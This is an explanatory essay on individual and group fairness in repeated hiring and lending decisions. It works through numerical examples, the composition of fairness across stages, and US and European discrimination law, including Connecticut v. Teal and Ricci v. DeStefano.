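# Individual fairness and group fairness in repeated decisions, and when the law turns on each

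## What the two kinds of fairness require, and how repeated decisions change them

Individual fairness and group fairness are two standards for judging how lenders, employers and public bodies choose among people. Individual fairness requires a decision maker to treat two people similarly if they are similar in ways relevant to the decision. Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the selection rate or the error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups, usually defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. Both ideas predate the mathematical definitions that computer scientists gave them. The principle of treating like cases alike goes back to Aristotle, and American courts have weighed differences between groups in hiring since the early 1970s.

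Individual fairness and group fairness can require different decisions about the same applicants. Much of the research on them considers a single round, with one pool of people and one rule for choosing among them. But lenders, employers and public bodies make decisions repeatedly. These decisions are sequential when earlier ones affect who is considered later, what the decision maker knows about those people, or what those people are like by then.

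### Individual fairness as a formula

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a similarity measure, written d(x, y), which gives a number for how far apart any two people x and y are for the decision in hand. A distance of zero means no relevant difference; a distance of one is as far apart as two people can be. The decision procedure, M, then gives each person a probability of each outcome, so that one applicant might face a 75% chance of acceptance and another a 40% chance. The procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

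D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the gap between the two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are yes and no, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 75%. Later authors often write the same condition with a separate constant L, so that the difference in chances may not exceed L times the distance. In the original the scale of d does that work.

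The formula uses probabilities because a strict cutoff gives no chance to the person just below the line and certainty to the person just above it, although the two barely differ. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that where people's features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the formula give everyone the same answer. A decision maker who wants to satisfy the formula and still choose between people has to let the chance of a yes rise gradually.

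Dwork and colleagues do not trust the deciding firm to supply the similarity measure alone. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to continual revision. Ideally, it would reflect how similar people truly are, or otherwise be the best approximation society can agree on. The firm keeps its commercial freedom, since one card issuer may seek customers with poor credit and another customers with good credit while both use the same measure of creditworthiness. But nobody has a settled way to produce such a measure, and Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, suggests that this has held back individual fairness in practice.

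### Two group standards and a worked conflict

Group fairness has many versions. Demographic parity, also called equal selection rates, means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. Equal opportunity means that people who would succeed if chosen are selected at the same rate in each group. A decision maker can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, but checking equal opportunity also requires knowing how people turn out.

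Suppose an employer has 90 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant scored either 70 or 50 on a test. The employer could set a cutoff of 60, or it could take the top-scoring 45% of each group.

| Applicants | Cutoff of 60 | 45% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, scored 70 (60 people) | 60 accepted | 45 accepted, 15 refused |
| Group A, scored 50 (40 people) | 40 refused | 40 refused |
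| Group B, scored 70 (30 people) | 30 accepted | 30 accepted |
| Group B, scored 50 (70 people) | 70 refused | 15 accepted, 55 refused |
| Selection rates, A and B | 60% and 30% | 45% and 45% |

The cutoff treats everyone with the same score alike. A candidate with a 70 has a 100% chance of selection and a candidate with a 50 has none, so the cutoff satisfies the formula provided that the measure puts those scores at the full distance of one. Equal selection rates violate the formula under any measure based only on the score. Even if the employer draws lots among tied candidates, a candidate with a 70 has a 75% chance in group A and a 100% chance in group B, while a candidate with a 50 has no chance in group A and about a 21% chance in group B.

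Changing how people are selected doesn't solve this. Let p be the chance given to everyone who scored 70 and q the chance given to everyone who scored 50. Group A's selection rate is then 0.6p + 0.4q and group B's is 0.3p + 0.7q, so the gap is 0.3(p − q). It closes only when p equals q, which means ignoring the test and entering all 200 people in one lottery. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report the same pattern across the research they survey, with both kinds of fairness holding together under common conditions only in trivial cases.

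The more two groups differ, the further apart an individually fair procedure can push their selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap in selection rates equals the earthmover distance, the least total movement needed to make one group's distribution match the other's. Here 30% of group A would have to move from a score of 70 to 50, so the largest gap is 0.3 times the distance between those scores. With that distance set at one, the largest gap is 30 percentage points, which is the gap the cutoff produces. Two groups with the same distribution of scores would get equal selection rates from individual fairness alone.

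Equal opportunity may support either plan, depending on how accurately the test predicts success. If everyone who scored 70 would succeed in the job and nobody who scored 50 would, the cutoff selects everyone in both groups who would succeed, while the 45% plan selects only three-quarters of those in group A. Real tests are less reliable. Suppose 80% of those who scored 70 would succeed, and 40% of those who scored 50. Group A then contains 64 people who would succeed and group B contains 52. The cutoff selects 48 of the 64 (75%) but only 24 of the 52 (46%), while the 45% plan selects 56% and 58%. An employer committed to equal opportunity would want the cutoff if the test were perfect, and something close to equal selection rates if it were this unreliable. Switching from the cutoff to the 45% plan would reduce the expected number of successful recruits from 72 to 66.

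Equal selection rates do not protect individuals inside a group, either. The employer could reach 45% in group B by taking 45 people who scored 50 and refusing all 30 who scored 70. Individual fairness rules this out, because two people who scored 70 are at a distance of zero, yet the one in group B would have no chance of a place and the one in group A would have a 75% chance. Dwork and colleagues describe a real-world variant in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take little care to invite the strongest. The firms can later use those candidates' poor performance as an excuse for not considering the group at all.

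### What a refused applicant can prove

The two standards also differ in the evidence needed to prove a breach. Ben-David and colleagues propose that a standard is individual if, whenever a rule breaks it, some small set of people, no larger than a fixed number, is enough to prove the breach, whatever happens to everyone else. They check the proposal against the standards in common use, and for the formula above the number is two. Under the 45% plan, a refused applicant from group A who scored 70 can prove a breach by finding an accepted applicant from group B with the same score, however the employer treats other applicants.

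Neither equal selection rates nor equal opportunity has this property. The cutoff selected 60% of group A and 30% of group B. If 75 more people from group B apply and all score 70, group B's rate rises to 105 out of 175, or 60%. The cutoff now satisfies equal selection rates, though none of the first 200 decisions has changed.

This matters to a plaintiff because she has to show that she herself was harmed. The pair of applicants is direct evidence of that. A woman in group B who scored 50 and was rejected under the cutoff can show that her group fared badly, but the 45% plan would have given her only 15 chances in 70. Pairs also have weaknesses as evidence. The formula is symmetrical, so it can show that two people were treated unequally but not which of them was harmed. For that reason, Ben-David and colleagues want individual standards to include a ranking of outcomes. They also describe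 a case in which only one of many similar applicants is accepted. All the others can prove unfairness, but the decision maker can defeat their claims by rejecting the one who was accepted, which helps nobody. A plaintiff must also obtain the other person's file, which is often the hardest part.

A claim about rates needs many decisions to support it, and early in a sequence there are too few. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) imagines a company that has seen six candidates, three from each group, and hired one from the first group and two from the second. The hiring rates are therefore one third and two thirds. If the company tossed a coin for every candidate, a gap at least that large would occur more than two times in three. After 1,000 candidates, 500 from each group, the same gap would be more than ten times the typical chance variation.

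Such counts also require someone to record group membership. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American employment discrimination law, voted in July 2026 to propose ending an annual form. Larger companies have used the form since 1966 to report the race and sex of their workers. It doesn't cover applicants, so it never measured selection rates directly, but outsiders would have less information without it.

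### Whether the conflict is one of principle

Binns argues that the two standards only appear to conflict, and that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. If the score gap between A and B reflects choices for which people are rightly held responsible, such as how hard they studied, the raw score is a proper similarity measure. The matching group standard is equal calibration, which means that a given score goes with the same success rate in each group, as it does in the 80% and 40% version of the example. If the gap reflects unjust circumstances, such as who could afford test preparation, equal selection rates become a reasonable group standard, and individual fairness needs an adjusted measure. In one of his illustrations, a college treats a score of 1500 from a disadvantaged applicant as equivalent to 1600 from someone else. The two standards conflict when a decision maker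 combines versions that assume different explanations of the gap, either by pairing the raw measure with equal selection rates, as in the example, or by pairing an adjusted measure with equal calibration.

On this view, the 15 refused applicants in group A have no separate complaint about individual fairness. They can only dispute the explanation behind the adjustment. The argument works for the 200 applicants, but the adjustment is harder to find than the college example suggests. Adding ten points to every score in group B changes nothing, because the same 90 people still have the highest scores. Adding 20 points brings group B's 50s level with group A's 70s. Thirty places then go to group B's top scorers, 130 people tie for the remaining 60, and an even lottery among them results in the selection of about 62% of group B and about 28% of group A. No flat bonus produces a 45% selection rate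 in both groups, but a measure based on rank within each group can. Such a measure resembles a rationale for affirmative action that Dwork and colleagues discuss, in which the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other.

So Binns seems right that using the formula does not require preferring the raw score. But someone still has to decide what caused the gap, and either answer leaves one group with fewer places. Binns concedes that this decision is hard empirically and politically. He also distinguishes individual fairness from what legal philosophers call individual justice, the idea that each person deserves to be assessed on her own circumstances and not by generalisation from others. An individually fair procedure does not achieve this, because it gives the same chances to everyone with the same recorded features, even if their lives differ greatly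 in ways the record omits.

Fleisher (2021) objects more directly in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that a college that refuses every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet capable applicants can rightly complain. Refusing all 200 people in the example satisfies the formula, since every difference in chances is zero. It also satisfies equal selection rates and equal opportunity, because each group's rate is zero on both measures. The objection therefore shows that none of these standards is sufficient, but it gives no reason to prefer group fairness. Dwork and colleagues accept that treating everyone identically always meets their condition, and they rely on the decision maker's own interests to choose among the procedures that qualify. That is a reasonable answer for an employer with 90 jobs to fill, but a poor one for a welfare office ordered to save money, which may gain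 from refusing everybody.

Fleisher's other objections concern the similarity measure. One way to build it is to ask human judges which people are alike, but their prejudices tend to be similar, so adding more judges does not cancel them out. A deeper problem is that someone must first decide which features are fair to count, so individual fairness presupposes the judgement it was meant to provide. The example supports this objection, because the formula cannot determine whether a 70 from group A and a 70 from group B are alike. In the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make a similar point with an employer that wants workers who will accept low pay. The employer could consistently treat applicants alike when they would accept the same pay, but few people would call that equality of opportunity.

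Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee may be unable to rank one candidate's charity work against another's science prizes, and may remain undecided even after the second candidate gains 20 points on a test. Numerical distances can't represent this, because the second candidate would have to be both closer to the ideal than before and exactly as close as before. Using a single test score hides the problem, but it returns when an employer weighs that score against anything else. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should remain in use as one method among several, a modest conclusion that his arguments support.

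### Stages, learning, feedback and precedent

Nothing in the formula or in the group rates refers to time, and a sequence of decisions complicates both in at least four ways.

Selection often runs in stages, with a test before an interview and an interview before an offer, and small gaps between groups multiply across the stages. If group B passes each of three stages at 90% of group A's rate, it ends with about 73% of group A's rate of offers. Equal pass rates at the last stage can also hide a large gap at the first, so the result depends on which stage one measures. For individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues prove that a fair first stage stays fair if later stages use only its output, but the guarantee no longer applies if an interviewer assesses the person afresh.

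The second complication is that an employer has to learn from its decisions. If it applies the cutoff, it never hires anyone who scored 50, so it never discovers that 40% of them would have succeeded. To find out, it has to explore, which means choosing people it knows little about to learn how they turn out. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to play them to learn which pays best. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes one fairness rule for such problems, which requires always favouring a better option over a worse one, even while their true worth is uncertain. That rule leaves an employer little freedom to experiment.

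Decisions also feed back into people's lives. A loan can build or damage a borrower's credit record, which the next lender sees. Nashed and colleagues contrast ordinary prediction, which takes each case separately, with models in which every action changes the probabilities of what comes next. A rule that looks fair in the first year may widen the gap between groups by the fifth, and one that looks unfair may narrow it. Feedback also raises the question of whether later decisions can compensate for earlier ones. Cano Córdoba considers a company that may let selection rates differ by at most 20 points. In its first 1,000 decisions, it accepts 50% of one group and 35% of the other. If the limit applies to the running total, the company may accept 50% and 72% in the next 1,000, even though that 22-point gap would exceed the limit on its own. This makes up for the second group's lower acceptance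 rate in the first round, but it does nothing for the people refused then, and applicants in the second round face different odds because of decisions about strangers.

Finally, later applicants can point to each decision as a precedent. Binns links individual fairness to the legal ideal that judges applying the same statutes and case law to identical cases should reach the same answer. A computer model meets that ideal until its owner retrains it. An applicant refused in June may then match one accepted in January, and somebody has to decide whether the change of rule is a relevant difference between them. Six decisions provide 15 pairs to compare and 1,000 provide 499,500, so a long record helps those who claim individual unfairness as well as those who compare rates between groups.

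### The legal routes

Under American law, a refused applicant can bring three main kinds of claim, none of which exactly matches a mathematical standard of fairness. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids it against "any individual". The plaintiff has to prove the motive, though courts sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. This is the legal claim closest to individual fairness, but it is narrower, because an employer that chooses between equally qualified applicants on a whim is individually unfair but may not have broken any discrimination law. If A and B were racial groups, the 15 people whom the 45% plan refuses could bring this kind of claim.

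Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The U.S. Supreme Court brought it into the law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". They did not require equal selection rates. They rejected preference for any group, minority or majority, and made business necessity the test.

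Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates the steps with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall.

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a substantial disparity. The height rule excludes far more women than men. EEOC regulations generally look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's.
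2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because workers must reach the top shelves.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need, such as providing step stools.

Members of group B could bring such a claim against the cutoff, since their selection rate is half of group A's. But the employer still wins if the test is closely enough related to the job and nobody can identify an alternative that works as well with less harm. European law on indirect discrimination is similar. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the decision maker must justify it objectively.

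The executive branch is putting pressure on American disparate-impact law. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and says that an employer at the second step need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC has since moved towards rescinding decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are executive positions, not court rulings, and the statute remains in force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 order does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

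The remaining route requires no comparison with anyone. An adverse decision is one that refuses, ends or worsens something for an identified person. Such a decision can itself trigger rights: a notice of reasons from an American lender, a fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, or, under European data protection law, safeguards against decisions made entirely by machine. These rights are closer to individual justice than to either mathematical standard, because they let a person contest the facts and reasoning in her own case. If the 200 applicants had applied for loans instead of jobs, each of the 110 refused under either plan would be entitled to reasons, whatever their group or score.

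## Promotion exams: Connecticut v. Teal and Ricci v. DeStefano

Many American public employers promote staff in stages. Candidates take a written exam, and managers then choose among those who pass. Each stage has its own selection rates, so a group that passes the exam at a lower rate can still be promoted at a similar rate overall. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982) and Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court considered how far an employer may use a later decision to correct a racial disparity in an earlier one.

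### The welfare supervisors

Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had provisionally promoted four Black employees, Winnie Teal, Rose Walker, Edith Latney and Grace Clark, to supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they first had to pass a written test, which they and 325 other candidates took in December 1978. All four failed. The figures below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) and leave out 22 candidates who were Hispanic or American Indian or whose race the state did not know.

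| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the test | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Won promotion, among those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 249% |
| Won promotion, among all who sat the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

The four sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action programme. Connecticut disputed that label, and the justices left the question open. Among those who had passed, black candidates were two and a half times as likely as white candidates to be promoted, which more than offset the exam's racial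 disparity.

The 68% figure falls short of the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies issued jointly and the EEOC now plans to withdraw. White candidates passed at a rate of 79.5%, so meeting the rule required a Black pass rate of at least 63.6%, or 31 of the 48 Black candidates. The number who passed was 26, five fewer than required, and Connecticut did not contest the point.

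The rule is crude because its result depends on which outcome one counts. If 95% of one group passes and 80% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 84%, which satisfies the rule, yet people in the lower-scoring group fail four times as often. The rule also doesn't account for how many people took the test. In Connecticut, the 25-point gap in pass rates helped the plaintiffs because it was almost four times the typical chance variation for groups of that size. The nine-point gap in promotions, on which the state relied, was less than twice the typical variation.

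### The "bottom line" defence

Connecticut argued that only the end result, the "bottom line", counted. Black candidates had been promoted at a higher rate than white candidates, so in the state's view the process as a whole had not harmed them. The trial court accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by five votes to four.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion starts from the wording of a Title VII provision that forbids an employer to classify employees in a way that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. The chance to compete for promotion is such an opportunity, and four people had lost it by failing the test. Brennan conceded that a neighbouring provision, on refusals to hire, might have supported the state's focus on results if it had stood alone. He also relied on earlier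 cases, including one in which an employer had refused to hire mothers of preschool children. The Court had found that this could violate Title VII even though women held 75 to 80% of the jobs.

Connecticut answered that employers in those cases had discriminated openly, whereas its test was neutral. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice had probed this kind of distinction by asking whether a balanced bottom line would also excuse requiring a score of 75 from Black candidates but only 65 from white candidates. If only the totals count, it is hard to see why it would not. Brennan answered that other people's promotions comfort the victim of a neutral barrier no more than the victim of an open one.

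The failed candidates' odds of promotion support him. The state's correction gave the 26 Black candidates who passed the test a 42% chance of promotion and left the 22 who failed with no chance. A comparison of overall rates treats the members of a group as interchangeable, so it counts favorable treatment of the 26 as compensation for the 22.

The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Connecticut, and the EEOC declined to join it. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies would not usually act against one part of a selection process if the process as a whole showed no adverse impact. But they had described this as a matter of enforcement discretion and had said that individuals could still sue, so Brennan concluded that the guidelines did not help the state.

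After the ruling, Connecticut could still win by proving that the test measured skills related to good supervision. This requirement is the part of disparate-impact law closest to individual fairness, because it in effect asks employers to justify how they judge candidates to be similar. If the test did not measure supervisory skill, two equally good supervisors who scored 64 and 66 were alike in every way that mattered, but the pass mark of 65 left one of them with no chance of promotion.

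Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that Title VII aims to protect individuals. But he argued that plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case prove their claim with group figures, so they cannot stop the employer from answering with group figures of its own. If only one Black candidate had taken the test, nobody could have brought such a claim.

The mix of plaintiffs supports Powell on this. Four white employees sued alongside Teal under a state law that required promotion exams to be job related. An irrelevant test wrongs candidates of every race, but Title VII gave white candidates no disparate-impact claim because they had passed at the higher rate. Only members of a group that did badly can therefore claim the right that Brennan called individual. But this does not settle which group figures to use, and the pass rates describe the barrier that Teal and the three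 other Black plaintiffs met.

In *Affirmative Action after Teal*, McConnell remarked on the justices' odd alignment. Brennan and his liberal colleagues repeatedly stressed the individual's right, while the conservatives dissented.

Powell also predicted that employers would stop using a test as a hurdle and instead merge it with everything else into one overall decision, so that they would answer only for the total. Had Connecticut done this, it could have met the four-fifths rule with six Black promotions alongside its 35 white ones, rather than the 11 it actually made. Congress closed part of this gap in 1991, when it allowed a plaintiff to challenge the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that combines test results, ratings and seniority into one inseparable score may still have to defend only its totals. *The Bottom Line Limitation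 to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power*, a law review article written after the ruling, argues that courts should reject bottom-line reasoning more widely, even where most observers had assumed it would apply.

### How fair steps combine into an unfair process

A process can meet the four-fifths rule at every stage and still fail it overall, because the gaps multiply. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups enter a three-stage process. Group A's pass rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, so its numbers fall to 600, then 300, then 120. Group B passes each stage at 85% of group A's rate, which satisfies the rule. Its pass rates are 51%, 42.5% and 34%, so its numbers fall to 510, then 217, then 74. Group B's overall offer rate is therefore 61% of group A's, because 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614. Each of the three stages would need a ratio of about 93% to guarantee four-fifths overall. In Connecticut,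 multiplying the ratios had the opposite effect, because the ratio was 0.68 on the exam but 2.49 for promotions among those who passed, which gives 1.70 overall.

An official would have to check both the individual stages and the total to catch both Connecticut's test and the 61% in the three-stage case. The three-stage case is also harder to bring to court than Teal's, because the plaintiff has to single out a practice and none of the three stages has a ratio below four-fifths. A statistical test would give her stronger evidence. With 1,000 people in each group, first-stage pass rates of 60% and 51% differ by four times the typical chance variation.

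Individual chances multiply as well. If two candidates are at a distance of 0.1, the individual fairness formula allows their chances to differ by up to ten percentage points. Suppose one has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages and the other has an 80% chance. Each stage satisfies the formula, but their chances of passing all three are 73% and 51%, a gap of 22 points.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study such combinations systematically in *Fairness Under Composition*. They prove that components that are individually fair in isolation may not form a fair system. They also prove that careful combination can sometimes produce a fair system from components that seem unfair, and they describe cases in which group measures are misleading about a combined system.

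The possibility of building a fair system out of unfair-looking parts does not support Connecticut's defence, because a correction has to reach the people who need it, and Connecticut's applied only to candidates who had already passed. The 22 who failed had no chance of promotion, however the state chose among the 26 who passed.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar result for a relaxed version of equal opportunity, in which the groups' rates may differ by a small factor, 1 + ε. It shows that a sequence of fair stages can be unfair overall, and it identifies conditions under which fair stages make the whole sequence fair.

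An employer can go wrong by testing each stage on the full pool of applicants. Suppose each group contains 100 people who would succeed in the job. In each group, 50 of them would pass a CV screen and 50 would pass an interview, so either step alone gives exactly equal opportunity. In group A, the same 50 people would pass both. In group B, the 50 who would pass the interview are the 50 the screen rejects. Used one after the other, the two steps select 50 of the people who would succeed from group A and none from group B. The employer would discover the problem by checking the interview's results among the people who passed the screen.

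Multiplying chances makes unfairness grow gradually, but Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that unfairness can be arbitrarily large after only two stages when people drop out and later decisions depend on who remains. In their example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer.

Suppose the company is certain to hire two equally able applicants. It puts one on a team of beginners and the other alongside a star. Under the same promotion rule, the one among the beginners is always promoted and the one beside the star never is. The distance between the two applicants is zero, but their chances of promotion are 100% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues add that naive auditing cannot uncover systematic unfairness in such processes. Each stage has to be designed with the others in mind, though Dwork and colleagues give constructions that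 leave some flexibility for later stages.

### New Haven cancels its results

A New Haven firefighter's chance of promotion also depended on how well colleagues scored and on how many posts opened before the ranked list of exam results expired. The city charter required the department to fill each vacancy with one of the three highest scorers on the list, which was valid for two years.

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took the exams for lieutenant and captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to develop and run them. The consultancy's staff interviewed officers, rode along with crews and oversampled minority firefighters when analysing the jobs, so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. The union contract required a written exam to count for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%. Each three-member oral panel had two minority members. The results appear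 in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

| Exam and group | Completed | Passed | Pass rate | Share of white pass rate | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | | 10 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 54% | 0 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 34% | 0 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | | 7 |
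| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 2 |

The pass rates on both exams fell far short of the four-fifths rule. But the captain exam shows how sensitive the rule is to small numbers and to the stage at which it is applied. Two more Black passes would have brought the Black pass rate to 62.5%, almost level with the white rate. Hispanic candidates passed at 59% of the white rate, but two of the eight ranked high enough for immediate promotion, compared with seven of the 25 white candidates, so their rate at that stage was 89% of the white rate. Regardless of the measure used, the city could not have considered any Black candidates for the 15 posts then vacant.

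Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. After five public meetings, the city's Civil Service Board split two to two, so the results did not take effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued for disparate treatment. The lead plaintiff, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia. He had paid a neighbour to record the study materials on tape and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

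The lower courts ruled for the city. The trial judge reasoned that New Haven had treated everybody the same, since all the candidates took the same test, the city discarded every result, and nobody was promoted. The mathematical definitions give this reasoning some support, because a cancelled exam satisfies both individual fairness and equal selection rates, as does Fleisher's imaginary college that refuses every applicant.

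Five justices looked instead at the city's reason for rejecting the results. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that New Haven had done so because the higher-scoring candidates were white, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a lawful justification. He rejected three proposed rules for when avoiding disparate-impact liability could justify such a decision before settling on a fourth. The firefighters argued that it never could, or at most only when the employer was actually in violation. Kennedy thought even the second rule would nearly halt voluntary compliance. The city argued that good faith should be enough. Kennedy feared that employers would then discard lawful tests at the first sign of a racial disparity and move toward quotas.

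The majority held that before an employer intentionally discriminates to avoid disparate impact, it must have a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable. A gap in pass rates is enough to open a case under *Teal*, but it does not meet this standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence that it would lose at the later steps, on job-relatedness or on alternatives. In Kennedy's view, the city had little evidence beyond the gap.

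New Haven had pointed to three alternatives:

- It could have weighted the oral exam at 70% and the written exam at 30%. Two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain would then have been in contention, but nobody had shown that these weights would measure ability equally well.
- It could have used banding, which means rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties. This would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Kennedy ruled it out because adopting it after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have violated the ban on adjusting test scores by race.
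- It could have sent candidates to an assessment centre, where they would have acted out realistic emergencies. The evidence for this came from brief remarks by a rival consultant, who had not studied the exams in detail and who also called them reasonably good.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, denied that Title VII's two prohibitions conflict. She reasoned that an employer that drops a doubtful test to comply with the law does not discriminate because of race. The high scorers had no vested right to promotion, and no one else had been promoted in their place. In her view the city needed only good cause to doubt the exams, and it had ample cause. It had taken the 60/40 weighting from a two-decade-old union contract without asking whether other methods might better identify good commanders. Nearby Bridgeport had shifted weight to its oral exam, and a witness from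 there said that minority firefighters held a third of the lieutenant and captain posts. Some New Haven candidates could get books and help from relatives in the fire service, while others waited a month and a half for books on back order. Ginsburg also noted that only one of the department's 107 officers was Black in the early 1970s, and only one of its 21 captains was in 2003.

Behind their argument about statutory wording, Kennedy and Ginsburg disagreed about the similarity measure. If the exam ranked firefighters by their ability to command, cancelling it took away something the top scorers had earned. But the top ten had no better claim than many of the people below them if the exam mainly measured memory for textbooks and access to those books. The majority announced a new standard and applied it itself, holding that the firefighters were entitled to judgment instead of leaving that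 question to the lower courts. The city therefore had no chance to gather evidence about the exam with the new standard in mind.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in a separate opinion that a jury could have found the city's legal worries to be a pretext, because the mayor had planned to overrule the board if it accepted the results.

### Adjusting a test before anyone takes it

Kennedy's opinion clearly allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But once employers have set out the criteria and candidates have prepared and competed, they may not, without strong evidence, discard the results because of their racial pattern.

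The legal scholar Pauline Kim builds on this distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that an employer that revises a hiring algorithm before using it takes nothing from anyone, because no candidate has earned a ranking under the earlier version and nobody has a right to the model the developers built first. Developers always choose among many possible models, with different training data, features and definitions of a good employee. Considering racial effects while choosing does not by itself treat any individual worse. New Haven's firefighters, by contrast, were identifiable people who had studied for a known exam.

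"Before" is harder to define when an employer hires continually. If an algorithm screens applicants every week, any change to it comes after one round and before the next. Kim's reasoning suggests that an employer may use January's results to redesign the rule for June, but may not reopen its January decisions.

Connecticut's pass mark is a harder case. Black candidates' average score was 6.7 percentage points below white candidates', and the state apparently chose 65 as the pass mark to reduce the disparity. Everyone faced the same mark, and nobody challenged the choice in the Supreme Court. After *Ricci*, that choice would look riskier. Banding would also have applied the same scoring method to everyone, but Kennedy said it would have been unlawful because of when and why the city adopted it. An employer that fixed the pass mark at 65 before the exam would face less legal risk.

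Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but doubted that designing a practice in advance makes so much difference. He wrote that an employer that deliberately designs its hiring to achieve a racial quota is still discriminating intentionally, "just one step up the chain". He thought the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that government will not discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel took up that question in its 2026 opinion.

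Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, make a related objection based on European law. They distinguish between measuring group outcomes and forcing them to be equal. An employer may check whether a criterion excludes one group disproportionately, drop the criterion and recruit more widely. But they argue that adjusting a model until it produces equal selection rates works like a quota. Where groups differ in their qualifications, developers can equalise the rates only by making the model undervalue some people's qualifications and overvalue others'. They think adjusting the model in advance is no defence, because the applicants then never receive an objective assessment.

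They rely on three rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates because a man's individual merits could override it. In *Abrahamsson*, a Swedish university had appointed a woman as professor although the selection board had ranked a man above her. The court ruled out preferring a less qualified woman in this way, even where the difference in merit is small.

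These rulings concern sex discrimination and the exceptions that European directives allow, so they do not settle what Title VII permits. The argument also depends on accurate records of qualifications. Poe and El Mestari acknowledge that equalising rates sometimes makes a model more accurate, but they attribute this to luck with an unrepresentative sample or to groups that did not really differ. Poor data may be common in hiring. A model trained on supervisors' past ratings, for example, learns their mistakes along with their good judgements.

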